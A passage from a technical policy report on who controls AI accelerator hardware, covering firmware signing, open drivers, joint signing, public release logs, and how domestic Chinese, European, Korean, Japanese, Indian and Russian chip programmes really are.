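At the end of 2025, Nova's developers still listed the part that would run graphics and computing as a next step. For training, Nova doesn't yet appear able to replace Nvidia's modules. Even once it can, it will still load Nvidia's signed firmware.

A third project suggests that closed source code will become easier to reconstruct. Its developers used AI tools to reverse-engineer Nvidia's main kernel module and released a replacement, nvdriver, at the end of November 2026. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) reports that existing CUDA programs run on it unchanged, and that it removes restrictions Nvidia placed on consumer cards, such as a block on direct data transfers between GPUs. The article lists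 nine GPU generations as supported.

The most thorough tests of nvdriver were on the Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. A machine with eight V100s passed all 77 tests in the project's set, according to OpenNET's *Первый выпуск nvdriver, написанного на Rust драйвера для GPU NVIDIA* (2026). The V100 predates the GSP, so these tests don't show how well the driver works on GPUs that need signed GSP firmware.

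People could use the same tools on the firmware. In 2022 the GSP file was an ordinary 64-bit RISC-V program with the names removed, so standard software could turn it back into readable instructions. Here the open instruction set does help an outside inspector. A state could use AI agents to analyse those 9.7 MB of machine code without asking Nvidia for the source, although the licence may forbid it. But the files don't contain the signing key, and nobody is known to be able to calculate a key of that size. As source code becomes easier to reconstruct, a vendor's control will depend more on the key.

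### What AMD and Tenstorrent let an owner rebuild

AMD opens more of the software above the firmware. Its GPU driver is part of the Linux kernel, and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source, including the compiler. An owner can change and rebuild nearly everything that runs on the server's CPU. The firmware inside the GPU is still closed, and a security processor checks AMD's signature on it.

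AMD is also opening some of the start-up code for its ordinary processors. openSIL, which it introduced in 2023, prepares the processor and its connections, a job previously done by closed code called AGESA. AMD planned to use it in products starting with the Venice generation of server processors. But openSIL runs only after the security processor has started, and it doesn't replace that processor's firmware or the firmware in AMD's accelerators.

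In 2023 AMD published source code for the firmware that manages encrypted virtual machines on one generation of its server processors. Outsiders can look for flaws in the code, but the processors still load only firmware that AMD has signed.

Tenstorrent, an accelerator company founded in Toronto, publishes its driver, its programming tools and much of the management firmware for its Blackhole cards, with instructions for compiling the firmware and writing it to a card. It releases some pieces, such as code that prepares the memory and network links, only as compiled binaries.

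| Layer | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | AMD accelerators | Tenstorrent Blackhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries and compiler | Mostly closed | Mostly open; owner can rebuild and run them | Open; owner can rebuild and run them |
| Kernel driver | Open; owner can rebuild and run it | Open; owner can rebuild and run it | Open; owner can rebuild and run it |
| Management firmware | Closed; needs Nvidia's signature | Closed; needs AMD's signature | Mostly open; owner can rebuild and run it |
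| Main computing circuits | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Buyers who choose this openness get lower performance. A Blackhole card has 32 GB of memory, compared with 141 GB in Nvidia's H200, so a large model needs many more cards. A laboratory could still use such cards for its most sensitive work, such as running a trained model on secret documents. It would have to guard them well, because a card that accepts firmware from its owner may also accept firmware from an intruder.

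### From source to binary

If Nvidia published the source of its GSP firmware, a ministry could compile it, remove the signature from Nvidia's official file, and compare the hashes of the two files. If the hashes differed, the mismatch alone would not reveal the cause. The ministry might have used a different version of the compiler, the official file might contain its build date, or Nvidia might have left a routine out of the published source.

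A reproducible build would remove the harmless causes of a mismatch. Nvidia would have to name the exact version of every tool, take out dates and folder names, and fix the order in which the tools combine the files. Anyone who compiled the source would then get 41f0, and a ministry that got something else would have reason to ask why.

A reproducible build doesn't protect against a corrupted compiler, because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same bad file. David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling can check for this corruption if the compiler's source is available. An inspector compiles that source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the source again. If the final file is identical to the suspect compiler, that compiler matches its source, unless someone has corrupted both compilers in the same way.

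Reproducible builds matter less for Nvidia's kernel modules, because owners can compile and run the modules themselves. According to Nvidia's instructions, the owner installs everything except the modules, then downloads the source for the same version and compiles it. An owner who uses the installer's prebuilt modules has to trust Nvidia that they match the source.

With signed firmware, the owner can't make this substitution. If the ministry found a flaw in the GSP source, its engineers might fix it in an afternoon, but they would then have to send the fix to Nvidia and wait for a signed release. During a dispute between the two governments, that release might never come.

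### Stolen certificates and forged microcode

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and later published some of the files it stole. The files included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, along with their secret keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, researchers found malicious programs carrying Nvidia's signature.

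These certificates were for Windows software, and no one has publicly reported that the thieves obtained GPU firmware keys. The theft shows that even a large, wealthy chip company can lose control of signing keys, and that an expiry date doesn't help if devices ignore it. Microsoft could block the stolen certificates in Windows, but a chip with a public key fixed in its ROM may have no way to reject firmware signed with the matching secret key after a theft. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the chip several public keys and fuses that retire them one at a time.

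Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. Nvidia published its kernel modules that May, but no public evidence links the two events, and the work had probably begun long before the theft.

Google researchers reported in 2025 that many AMD processors used an unsuitable calculation to check the signature on microcode. Someone with administrator access could therefore write new microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's, without stealing AMD's signing key. To prove it, the researchers made the processor's random number generator return 4 every time. AMD issued updates to correct the check.

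A vendor can therefore guard its key perfectly and still lose control of what its chips run. Outside scrutiny helped here, though the researchers had to work out AMD's secret checking method from the chips themselves. The flaw also let owners of vulnerable processors experiment on their own machines, using tools the researchers published for writing microcode. AMD had never offered owners that option, and its fix removed it for both owners and attackers.

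### Owner-held keys

OpenTitan's ownership transfer lets a new owner install a public key for part of the chip's software. If the owner of an accelerator could do the same for its firmware, the vendor could no longer block a firmware fix, but the owner would have to protect the matching private key as carefully as the vendor does. A ministry that lost the key might be unable to update thousands of accelerators, and anyone who stole it could sign firmware for all of them.

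A laboratory that rents GPUs in someone else's data centre wants Nvidia's signature check because it stops the data centre's operator from installing firmware that copies the weights. If the operator held the signing key, the check would protect the operator but not the laboratory. Attestation can resolve much of this conflict by showing the laboratory which key signed the firmware. Google's Pixel phones already do something similar when an owner installs a key for a different operating system. The phone's attestation identifies that key, so a bank or employer can decide whether to accept it. But the firmware beneath the operating system still needs Google's approval.

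Governments may also object to owners controlling the firmware. If the US Congress required chips to report their location, an owner who could replace the firmware might remove that function. A vendor subject to such a law would have good reason to refuse owners the signing key, even if it wanted to please foreign customers.

### Joint signing

Several parties can share control of a signing key so that none of them can use it alone. Nvidia's FSP checks signatures made with RSA, a method in which this is unusually simple. The public key is a pair of numbers, *N* and *e*, and the secret key is a number *d*. To sign a file with hash *h*, the vendor computes

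*s = hᵈ mod N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. The chip computes *sᵉ mod N* and accepts the file if the result is *h*. (Real systems first expand the hash to a standard format.)

The secret *d* can be split into two shares, *a* and *b*, so that *d = a + b*. One party computes *hᵃ* and the other computes *hᵇ*. Multiplying the results gives *hᵃ⁺ᵇ = hᵈ*, which is the signature, so the parties can sign without bringing the shares together.

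With tiny numbers, let *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and give the parties the shares 3 and 4. For a file with hash 4, they compute:

- 4³ mod 33 = 31
- 4⁴ mod 33 = 25
- 31 × 25 mod 33 = 16

The chip checks that 16³ mod 33 = 4 and accepts the file. The signature is the same as one made by a single party, so a vendor could adopt this method without changing the chip's circuits. But Nvidia has had the whole key for chips already sold, and nobody could verify that it had destroyed every copy. New chips would need a key whose shares the parties generated separately, which cryptographers have known how to do since the 1990s.

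A scheme that needs every share of the signing key lets one party block all updates. More elaborate schemes need only some of the shares, such as any three of five. An attacker would then have to steal three shares, and three parties would have to refuse to block a release. The organisation that manages the internet's address system has long had a similar rule, requiring at least three of seven appointed people to be present when its master key is used.

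Joint signing would protect a foreign buyer against a secret government order to the vendor if the other signers were outside that government's reach. Urgent fixes would take longer, and the parties would have to agree on who signs. Without the source code, a signer could confirm only that everyone had received the same file, but that would still make it harder to prepare a special version for one customer.

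### Public logs of signed releases

A public log achieves the same thing more cheaply. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can copy and nobody can alter unnoticed. The usual structure is a tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single number, the root, is left. In a log of four releases, the root is

*R = h(h(r₁, r₂), h(r₃, r₄))*

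where *r₁* to *r₄* are the hashes of the releases. To prove that release 3 is in the log, the vendor supplies *r₄* and *h(r₁, r₂)*. The customer combines them with *r₃* and checks that the result is *R*. With 1,024 releases, the proof needs only ten hashes. If someone later removes or alters an old entry, the root no longer fits.

Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. It records every version of the server software in the log, and a phone sends data only to a server whose attestation matches an entry. Apple could still release a harmful version, but it would have to record that version in the log, where researchers could find it.

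Owners of Nvidia accelerators could enforce a similar rule without new chips. Because the open kernel driver delivers the firmware, an owner could change the driver to deliver only files whose hashes are in the log. An intruder who controlled the server could remove the rule, so the owner would still need attestation to confirm which firmware had loaded.

A log needs people to monitor it. Its operator could show one version to a targeted customer and another to everyone else, unless independent witnesses compare the roots they receive and sign them. A log of closed firmware shows that a release exists but not what it does. A vendor could start a log now at little cost, while reproducible builds would take more work and owner-held keys would probably need a change to the chip or its start-up code.

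### A test with one changed line

Buyers can test how much control a vendor gives them by changing something harmless in the source, such as the version number, then compiling the result and trying to run it on an accelerator from the vendor's normal stock. Nvidia's kernel modules would pass this test. Its GSP firmware fails because Nvidia has not published the source, and it would still fail if Nvidia published the source but kept sole control of the signing key.

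A fuller trial would also test whether owners can control the firmware while tenants stay protected. Two laboratories that don't trust each other would compile the official firmware separately and check that both copies match the vendor's, apart from the signature. One laboratory would then correct a known flaw, sign the new version with its own key and load it. The other would act as a remote tenant and check whether the attestation reveals the change of key. Independent researchers would collect signed firmware from as many customers as possible and look for files missing from the log. Even one unlogged file would be strong evidence that the vendor, or someone who had stolen the vendor's key, had secretly signed firmware.

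## How much of a national accelerator is national?

If a foreign vendor won't share its signing key, a state can fund an accelerator whose key a domestic company holds, but much of that accelerator may still come from abroad. "National" can mean that a local company designed the chip and a local factory made it, or only that a local company licensed a processor core from Arm, had the chip made in Taiwan and bought the memory in South Korea.

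A buyer can tell such cases apart by asking who controls the instruction set, who designed the cores and with whose design software, which foundry made the logic, who made the memory, who packaged the chip, who writes and signs the firmware, and how many chips have shipped. Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data much faster than ordinary memory can.

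Foreign companies can interfere with a national accelerator in different ways, depending on what they supply. Arm can refuse to license its next core but can't change chips that already exist. A foundry can refuse an order or alter a chip. A company that sells chipmaking machines can withhold spare parts, but it would struggle to plant a trojan in one customer's design.

### What teardowns found in the Ascend 910C

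Huawei's Ascend accelerators are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei designs them, writes their firmware and maintains CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. Yet its best accelerator of 2025, the 910C, contained a lot of foreign silicon. In August 2025, TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, announced that it had released its first analyses of the 910C to subscribers. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the main findings public in October. TechInsights had opened several samples and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. It also found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of HBM.

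Analysts can often recognise a foundry from the dimensions of its transistors and wiring, so a teardown of this kind doesn't need the chip's layout. It doesn't check for trojans, and it identifies who made the parts only in the samples opened. Other 910Cs may contain parts from different manufacturers.

TSMC was not allowed to make these dies for Huawei. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei when the allegation surfaced in 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two. Those shipments needed roughly 2 million dies, so TSMC's dies could have covered all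 of them even if packaging had ruined one in five. China's leading foundry, SMIC, also made some Ascend dies in those years, but the number can't be determined from the shipment figures.

Huawei's suppliers stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while it was still legal. The United States announced restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues reported that Samsung exported 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and estimated China's total stock at 13 million. A Huawei 910C needs eight stacks, so that stock was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

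### The Ascend 950 and its memory

Huawei's accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make its dies with the N+3 process. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3 and found that the process packs transistors as densely as TSMC's N6 process from 2020. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines that print the finest patterns in one exposure, so it uses older machines and several exposures per layer. By Epoch AI's figures, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators.

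Defects are a bigger problem for large dies than for small ones. If defects fall at random with an average of *D* per square millimetre, the share of dies of area *A* that have none is

*Y = e^(−AD)*

Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies a defect density, *D*, of about 0.0026 per square millimetre. At that density, 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The formula gives 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres, and 35 per cent for the 950's, which measure about 400. Huawei probably chose smaller dies because a larger share of them would work.

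TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged in March that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. But Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, were running benchmarks on a 950PR by October, so that judgement was too pessimistic if the 950's dies do come from N+3. They report, however, that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target. Huawei sells the rest in versions with fewer cores or less memory.

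Memory is now the scarcer part. The 950 comes in two versions: the 950PR, designed for reading a prompt, and the 950DT, which has faster memory for generating the answer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from the Chinese company CXMT |
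| 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled from Samsung before the restrictions, or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, about a third of the units have foreign memory, but they provide over 40 per cent of the computing power because the 910C scores higher than the 950 on Epoch AI's measure. The group calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

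Even the type of memory in the 950PR is uncertain. Epoch AI infers from the chip's modest bandwidth and a purported photograph that it isn't HBM, while Shan and Patel describe their 950PR as having 128 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei's monitoring tool also labels the memory HBM, but that isn't independent evidence. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei hadn't named the source of its HBM.

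Chinese companies are making progress on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has started producing small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice as many data connections in the same area as the Korean companies' current products, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but someone still has to manufacture it.

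For now, Huawei may be getting more dependent on foreign memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. Smugglers reportedly have HBM attached to processors too weak for export controls to cover. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processor away. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. The account depends on anonymous dealers and gives no quantities. Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020.

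If the report is right, smuggling weakens security as well as independence. A model's weights pass through this memory, and a ministry that buys a 960DT to avoid foreign tampering could get memory that brokers, couriers and a repair workshop have handled, with no record of who had it when. An Nvidia accelerator bought legally would have a better-documented history.

### Packaging, rivals and the rest of the data centre

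Packaging is one of China's strengths, but large Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu still need foreign machines. Epoch AI lists Austrian, Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers of die-stacking equipment, and export controls don't cover much of it. The Dutch company Besi made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the last quarter. Huawei is stacking layers of logic to make up for SMIC's older process, starting with part of a phone chip in 2026. It plans to do the same with its Ascend chips from 2030, so it will need more of this equipment. Chinese substitutes are appearing, including a bonding machine that Naura introduced in March 2026.

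An accelerator also needs processors and network switches. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was using shell companies to get TSMC to make its data-centre processors and some of its switches. If so, even an Ascend accelerator made entirely in China would sit in a server with Taiwanese chips.

The Ascend's main cores use Huawei's own instruction set, but Shan and Patel found smaller cores inside the 950PR that use Arm's. Huawei has said since 2019 that it has permanent rights to one version of Arm's instruction set. The design software Huawei uses for the Ascend is unknown. In 2023 Huawei announced that it had developed design tools with Chinese partners for 14-nanometre and older processes, but these would not be enough for N+3.

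Huawei's Chinese rivals face the same shortages. SMIC makes chips for Cambricon, whose accelerators are popular with ByteDance. Biren designed its first accelerator to be made by TSMC, which suspended production in 2022 after new American rules. Cambricon and Biren, along with Baidu and Alibaba, now compete with Huawei for CXMT's HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028.

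### European designs from Taiwanese factories

DARE, the European RISC-V project, has €240 million for March 2025 to February 2030. EuroHPC JU describes three chiplets, separate dies that designers can combine in one package: a general-purpose processor, a vector accelerator for scientific computing and an AI accelerator for running trained models. The project is supposed to take all three to a finished layout and a first production run "in advanced CMOS technology nodes", but EuroHPC JU doesn't name a foundry. The money has to cover designs and software for 38 partners, so it can't also buy a factory. By comparison, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 alone, according to Patel and colleagues.

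The partners have changed since the project began. Codasip, which was due to lead the general-purpose processor, put itself up for sale in July 2025, though EuroHPC JU still lists it as a participant. Its buyer could come from any country. The French company Atos, another partner, agreed that summer to sell its supercomputer business to the French state, which brought a supplier under closer public control. A government that funds a processor core therefore needs a contract that keeps the source code available if the designer is sold.

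SiPearl, a French company, is further along with its Rhea chips, which are general-purpose processors and not accelerators. Rhea1 has 80 cores, all licensed from Arm, and TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process. Semidynamics and SiPearl (2026) said in May that Rhea1 was being manufactured and would go into JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. JUPITER already does most of its computing on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. SiPearl's next processor, Rhea2, is meant for the Alice Recoque supercomputer in France, and it is not known which foundry will make it.

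SiPearl and Semidynamics, a Barcelona company, announced a joint system for AI inference. SiPearl will provide the Arm-based processor and Semidynamics an accelerator based on RISC-V. Semidynamics' chief executive called the system "European-controlled compute". Jon Peddie Research's *Semidynamics and SiPearl aim for sovereign AI at rack scale* reports that Semidynamics has completed a 3-nanometre design with TSMC and that SK Hynix has invested in the company. TSMC would thus make both halves of the system, and it has already stopped orders from Chinese designers because of American rules.

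Europe has few alternatives. Intel makes advanced chips in Ireland, but it is an American company. TSMC owns 70 per cent of the factory it is building in Dresden with three European partners. The finest process planned there is in the 12-to-16-nanometre range, several generations behind the one needed for an accelerator like Semidynamics'.

The German and Dutch innovation agencies announced a joint project on AI chip design in September 2026. Jelle Prins, a co-founder of NADI, told The Irish Times that using Nvidia's chips for inference was like "doing your shopping with a truck", which suggests that the project is aimed at inference. The project's foundry, memory supplier and instruction set are unknown.

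### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea comes closest to a modern accelerator made of domestic parts. The start-up Rebellions presented its REBEL-Quad in 2025. Samsung makes the chip's four logic dies with a 4-nanometre process, supplies the HBM3E and packages the chip. Samsung could tamper with any of the silicon it handles, which is most of it, but the Korean government can inspect the company. FuriosaAI, another Korean start-up, chose TSMC to make its RNGD accelerator and bought the HBM from SK Hynix. Both chips depend on foreign chipmaking machines, particularly those of the Dutch company ASML.

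Japan has experienced chip designers but no advanced foundry in operation. The Japanese company PEZY Computing, for example, relies on TSMC to make its SC4s accelerator with a 5-nanometre process. Rapidus, founded in 2022, is trying to fill the gap with a 2-nanometre factory in Hokkaido. By 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus. The company demonstrated working transistors in July 2025 and planned to start mass production in 2027.

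Rapidus would own the factory, but the process comes from IBM and the most important machines from ASML. In a dispute, either supplier could slow Rapidus down by withholding help or spare parts. But neither would handle customers' layouts or finished wafers, so a Japanese designer who feared tampering would still benefit from using Rapidus.

India has made a chip with more domestic steps by accepting lower performance. In February 2025 the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and India's space agency announced IRIS, a spacecraft controller based on SHAKTI, a family of RISC-V cores that the institute publishes. The state-owned Semiconductor Laboratory near Chandigarh made IRIS with a 180-nanometre process, and an Indian company packaged it. IRIS can help control a rocket, but nobody could train a large model on chips like it. India's state computing agency, C-DAC, has been designing a supercomputer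 processor called AUM, which uses cores from Arm and a 5-nanometre process from TSMC.

### Russia after February 2022

Russia has already had to find out how useful a national chip design is when the chips are made abroad. The Moscow company MCST designed the Elbrus processors, including their cores and instruction set, while Baikal Electronics, also Russian, built its processors around cores licensed from Arm. TSMC made the main chips for both companies. These were ordinary computer and server processors, which are easier to make than accelerators.

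TSMC stopped supplying Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, in line with new export controls. In May, British sanctions also cut MCST and Baikal Electronics off from Arm's technology. Losing Arm mattered little to MCST, which had spent twenty years designing processors with its own instruction set, but like Baikal, which licensed its cores, it couldn't get its chips made.

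MCST turned to Mikron, a factory near Moscow whose finest process was 90 nanometres. The Elbrus-8C had used TSMC's 28-nanometre process, which was three generations newer. Each generation roughly doubled the number of transistors in a given area, so the same circuits would need about eight times as much silicon at Mikron. Engineers would also have to draw a new layout, because the old one followed TSMC's design rules. A 2022 government plan aimed for 28-nanometre production in Russia by 2030, nearly twenty years after TSMC reached it.

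Baikal Electronics also had trouble getting its remaining dies packaged in Russia. The newspaper *Vedomosti* reported in 2024 that more than half of one batch was defective. The company blamed badly adjusted equipment and inexperienced staff.

The processors already in Russia kept working. MCST wrote the firmware for Elbrus and could update it without a foreign company's approval. The national design therefore protected owners from having their processors shut off remotely, but not from losing the supply of new ones. An open design would have done no better, since no factory in Russia could have built it at 28 nanometres. Huawei lost TSMC as an official supplier in 2020 and recovered because China already had SMIC, which had been importing chipmaking machines for years.

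### The programmes layer by layer

These tables cover the chips with enough public information to compare. The German-Dutch project would have "unknown" in almost every row.

| Layer | Ascend 950 (China, 2026) | Rhea1 (Europe, 2026) | Semidynamics accelerator (Europe, 2026) | DARE chiplets (Europe, due by 2030) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Huawei's own, plus Arm | Arm | RISC-V | RISC-V |
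| Core design | Huawei | Arm | Semidynamics | European partners |
| Design software | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Foundry | SMIC, by most accounts | TSMC | TSMC | Unknown |
| HBM | Partly Chinese, partly smuggled, partly unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Packaging | Probably Chinese, with foreign machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Firmware and signing | Huawei | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
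| Volume | About 1.07 million in 2026 (estimate) | In production in May 2026 | None known | None known |
| Public RTL | No | No | No | Unknown |

| Layer | REBEL-Quad (South Korea, 2025) | PEZY-SC4s (Japan, 2025) | IRIS (India, 2025) | Elbrus-8C (Russia, until 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Rebellions' own | PEZY's own, plus RISC-V | RISC-V | MCST's own |
| Core design | Rebellions | PEZY | IIT Madras | MCST |
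| Design software | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Foundry | Samsung | TSMC | Semiconductor Laboratory | TSMC |
| HBM | Samsung | Unknown | None | None |
| Packaging | Samsung | Unknown | Indian company | Unknown |
| Firmware and signing | Rebellions | Unknown | Unknown | MCST |
| Volume | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public RTL | No | No | SHAKTI cores only | No |

The software used to design these accelerators is unknown in every case. American companies, mainly Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market for advanced chip design software, so most of the designers probably use their tools. A state worried about corrupted tools could already demand, at almost no cost, a list of the tools and versions its own designers use.

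A chip's use of RISC-V is also a poor guide to how much of the rest is domestic. IRIS and Semidynamics' accelerator both use RISC-V, but IRIS is made in an Indian factory and Semidynamics' chip in a Taiwanese one. REBEL-Quad doesn't use RISC-V for its main cores, yet it is more domestic than any of the European chips.

### What a foreign partner can read

Most of these chips are as closed as Nvidia's. Huawei has published many parts of CANN, according to Epoch AI, so developers can change some of the software that runs on Ascend servers. The Ascend's RTL and the firmware that controls the chip are still secret. Semidynamics describes its designs as proprietary, even though the instruction set is open. SiPearl can't publish the designs of Rhea1's cores because they belong to Arm.

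A foreign partner that replaced its Nvidia accelerators with Ascends or a Semidynamics system would therefore gain no new way to check its hardware. Buying from two suppliers under different governments might still help, since the partner would lose its whole supply only if both cut it off at once.

Governments that fund new designs through a programme like DARE could make the grants conditional on publishing the RTL. If the partners refused for commercial reasons, they could at least let laboratories in all 13 countries examine the source and the layouts. Otherwise, a Greek ministry will have to trust a Spanish or Dutch company's claims about the chip, much as it now trusts Nvidia's.

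### What the domestic parts cost in performance

Huawei's 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which started shipping in 2022, and moves data to and from memory at a similar speed. Nvidia's current chips are much further ahead:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
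| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a Huawei customer gets 3.4 times less arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth. Generating a chatbot's answers often depends mostly on bandwidth, so a ministry that runs a finished model on secret documents may lose little by choosing Huawei. A laboratory that trains models would lose a lot more, because training needs arithmetic.

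Huawei also can't make enough chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, or half a per cent of Nvidia's output. That is still slightly more than the 100,000 H100s in Colossus, the cluster xAI opened in 2024. China could in principle fill one very large data centre a year with accelerators whose logic and HBM are both Chinese, but it couldn't supply its whole AI industry that way.

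Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. It also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because Huawei has since brought its next chips forward by several quarters (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*). The 960DT is now due in early 2027 with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth (ServerNews, 2026, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*). On paper, that is more bandwidth than Nvidia's B300 has, but well below the 22 TB/s of its Rubin. However, the 960DT reportedly needs Korean memory, so Huawei may be narrowing the gap by relying more on foreign suppliers.

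Software used to make the gap wider. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI still rates CANN as years behind CUDA. But Shan and Patel, who tested the hardware themselves, call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main tools in September 2026, which supports their view.

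A domestic chip doesn't have to be this far behind. Rebellions says its REBEL-Quad performs 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, about as many as an H100 and twice as many as a 950DT. South Korea loses less performance by manufacturing at home because Samsung can buy the chipmaking machines that SMIC can't. Countries without such a foundry have to choose between a competitive chip made abroad and a slow one made in their own factories.

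### Evidence that foreign suppliers are gone

A company's statement that its chip is fully domestic is weak evidence, especially if nobody has named the source of the memory. Independent laboratories could buy Ascends from ordinary customers and open them, as TechInsights did with the 910C. If a quarter of 950DTs contain smuggled memory, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, laboratories would need to open only 11 chosen at random to have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. They should identify the maker of every die in the package, and do the same for the processors and switches in the server. They should repeat the work each year, because a company can send its best domestic parts to the first customers and use up foreign stock later.

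Production figures will soon provide a second check. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. Researchers can estimate how many HBM stacks CXMT and XMC make from their factory capacity, then divide by the number of stacks in each accelerator to find how many accelerators they could supply. If Huawei ships far more HBM-equipped Ascends than that in 2027, the extra memory is coming from somewhere else. If shipments and domestic production rise together, and teardowns also find domestic HBM, Huawei can credibly claim to have solved its largest supply problem.

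It is harder to show that a factory could keep running without foreign machines. SMIC would have to run its N+3 lines at steady yields for a year or more without imported spare parts, foreign technicians or foreign software updates. Rapidus, which relies on ASML's machines and IBM's process, would almost certainly fail the same test in its first years. A programme meant only to prevent tampering doesn't need to pass this test, but it does need to show that domestic staff control the layout, the masks, the packaging line and the signing keys, and it should let outside inspectors watch.

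European programmes are at an earlier stage. DARE could start by publicly naming the foundry for each of its three chiplets, the supplier of any HBM, and the company that will hold the firmware keys.

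## Can an open design be used without trusting the factory?

A state that designs its own accelerator usually has to send the layout to a foreign foundry, and it can't fully inspect the chips that come back without destroying them. Some methods for using such chips anyway hide the design from the factory. Others let the factory see everything but leave it little chance to do harm, because the owner loads the circuit later, checks every result or splits a secret among chips from different factories. Publishing a design makes the hiding methods much less useful, but works well with the others.

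### Hiding the design

A foundry builds a chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and the finest wires. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes these lower layers and a factory that the designer trusts adds the wiring above them. The trusted factory can be much older, because the upper wires are thicker. The advanced foundry sees millions of gates with many of their connections missing. If it can't tell which gate controls whether a program can read protected memory, it doesn't know where to put a trojan.

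However, the gates' positions reveal a lot about the missing wires. Layout software places connected gates close together to keep the wires short, so two unconnected wire ends that lie near each other probably join. In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used such clues to reconnect 96 per cent of the missing wires correctly in a set of test circuits. Designers can respond by spreading the gates out or moving more wires to the upper layers, but this makes the chip larger and slower.

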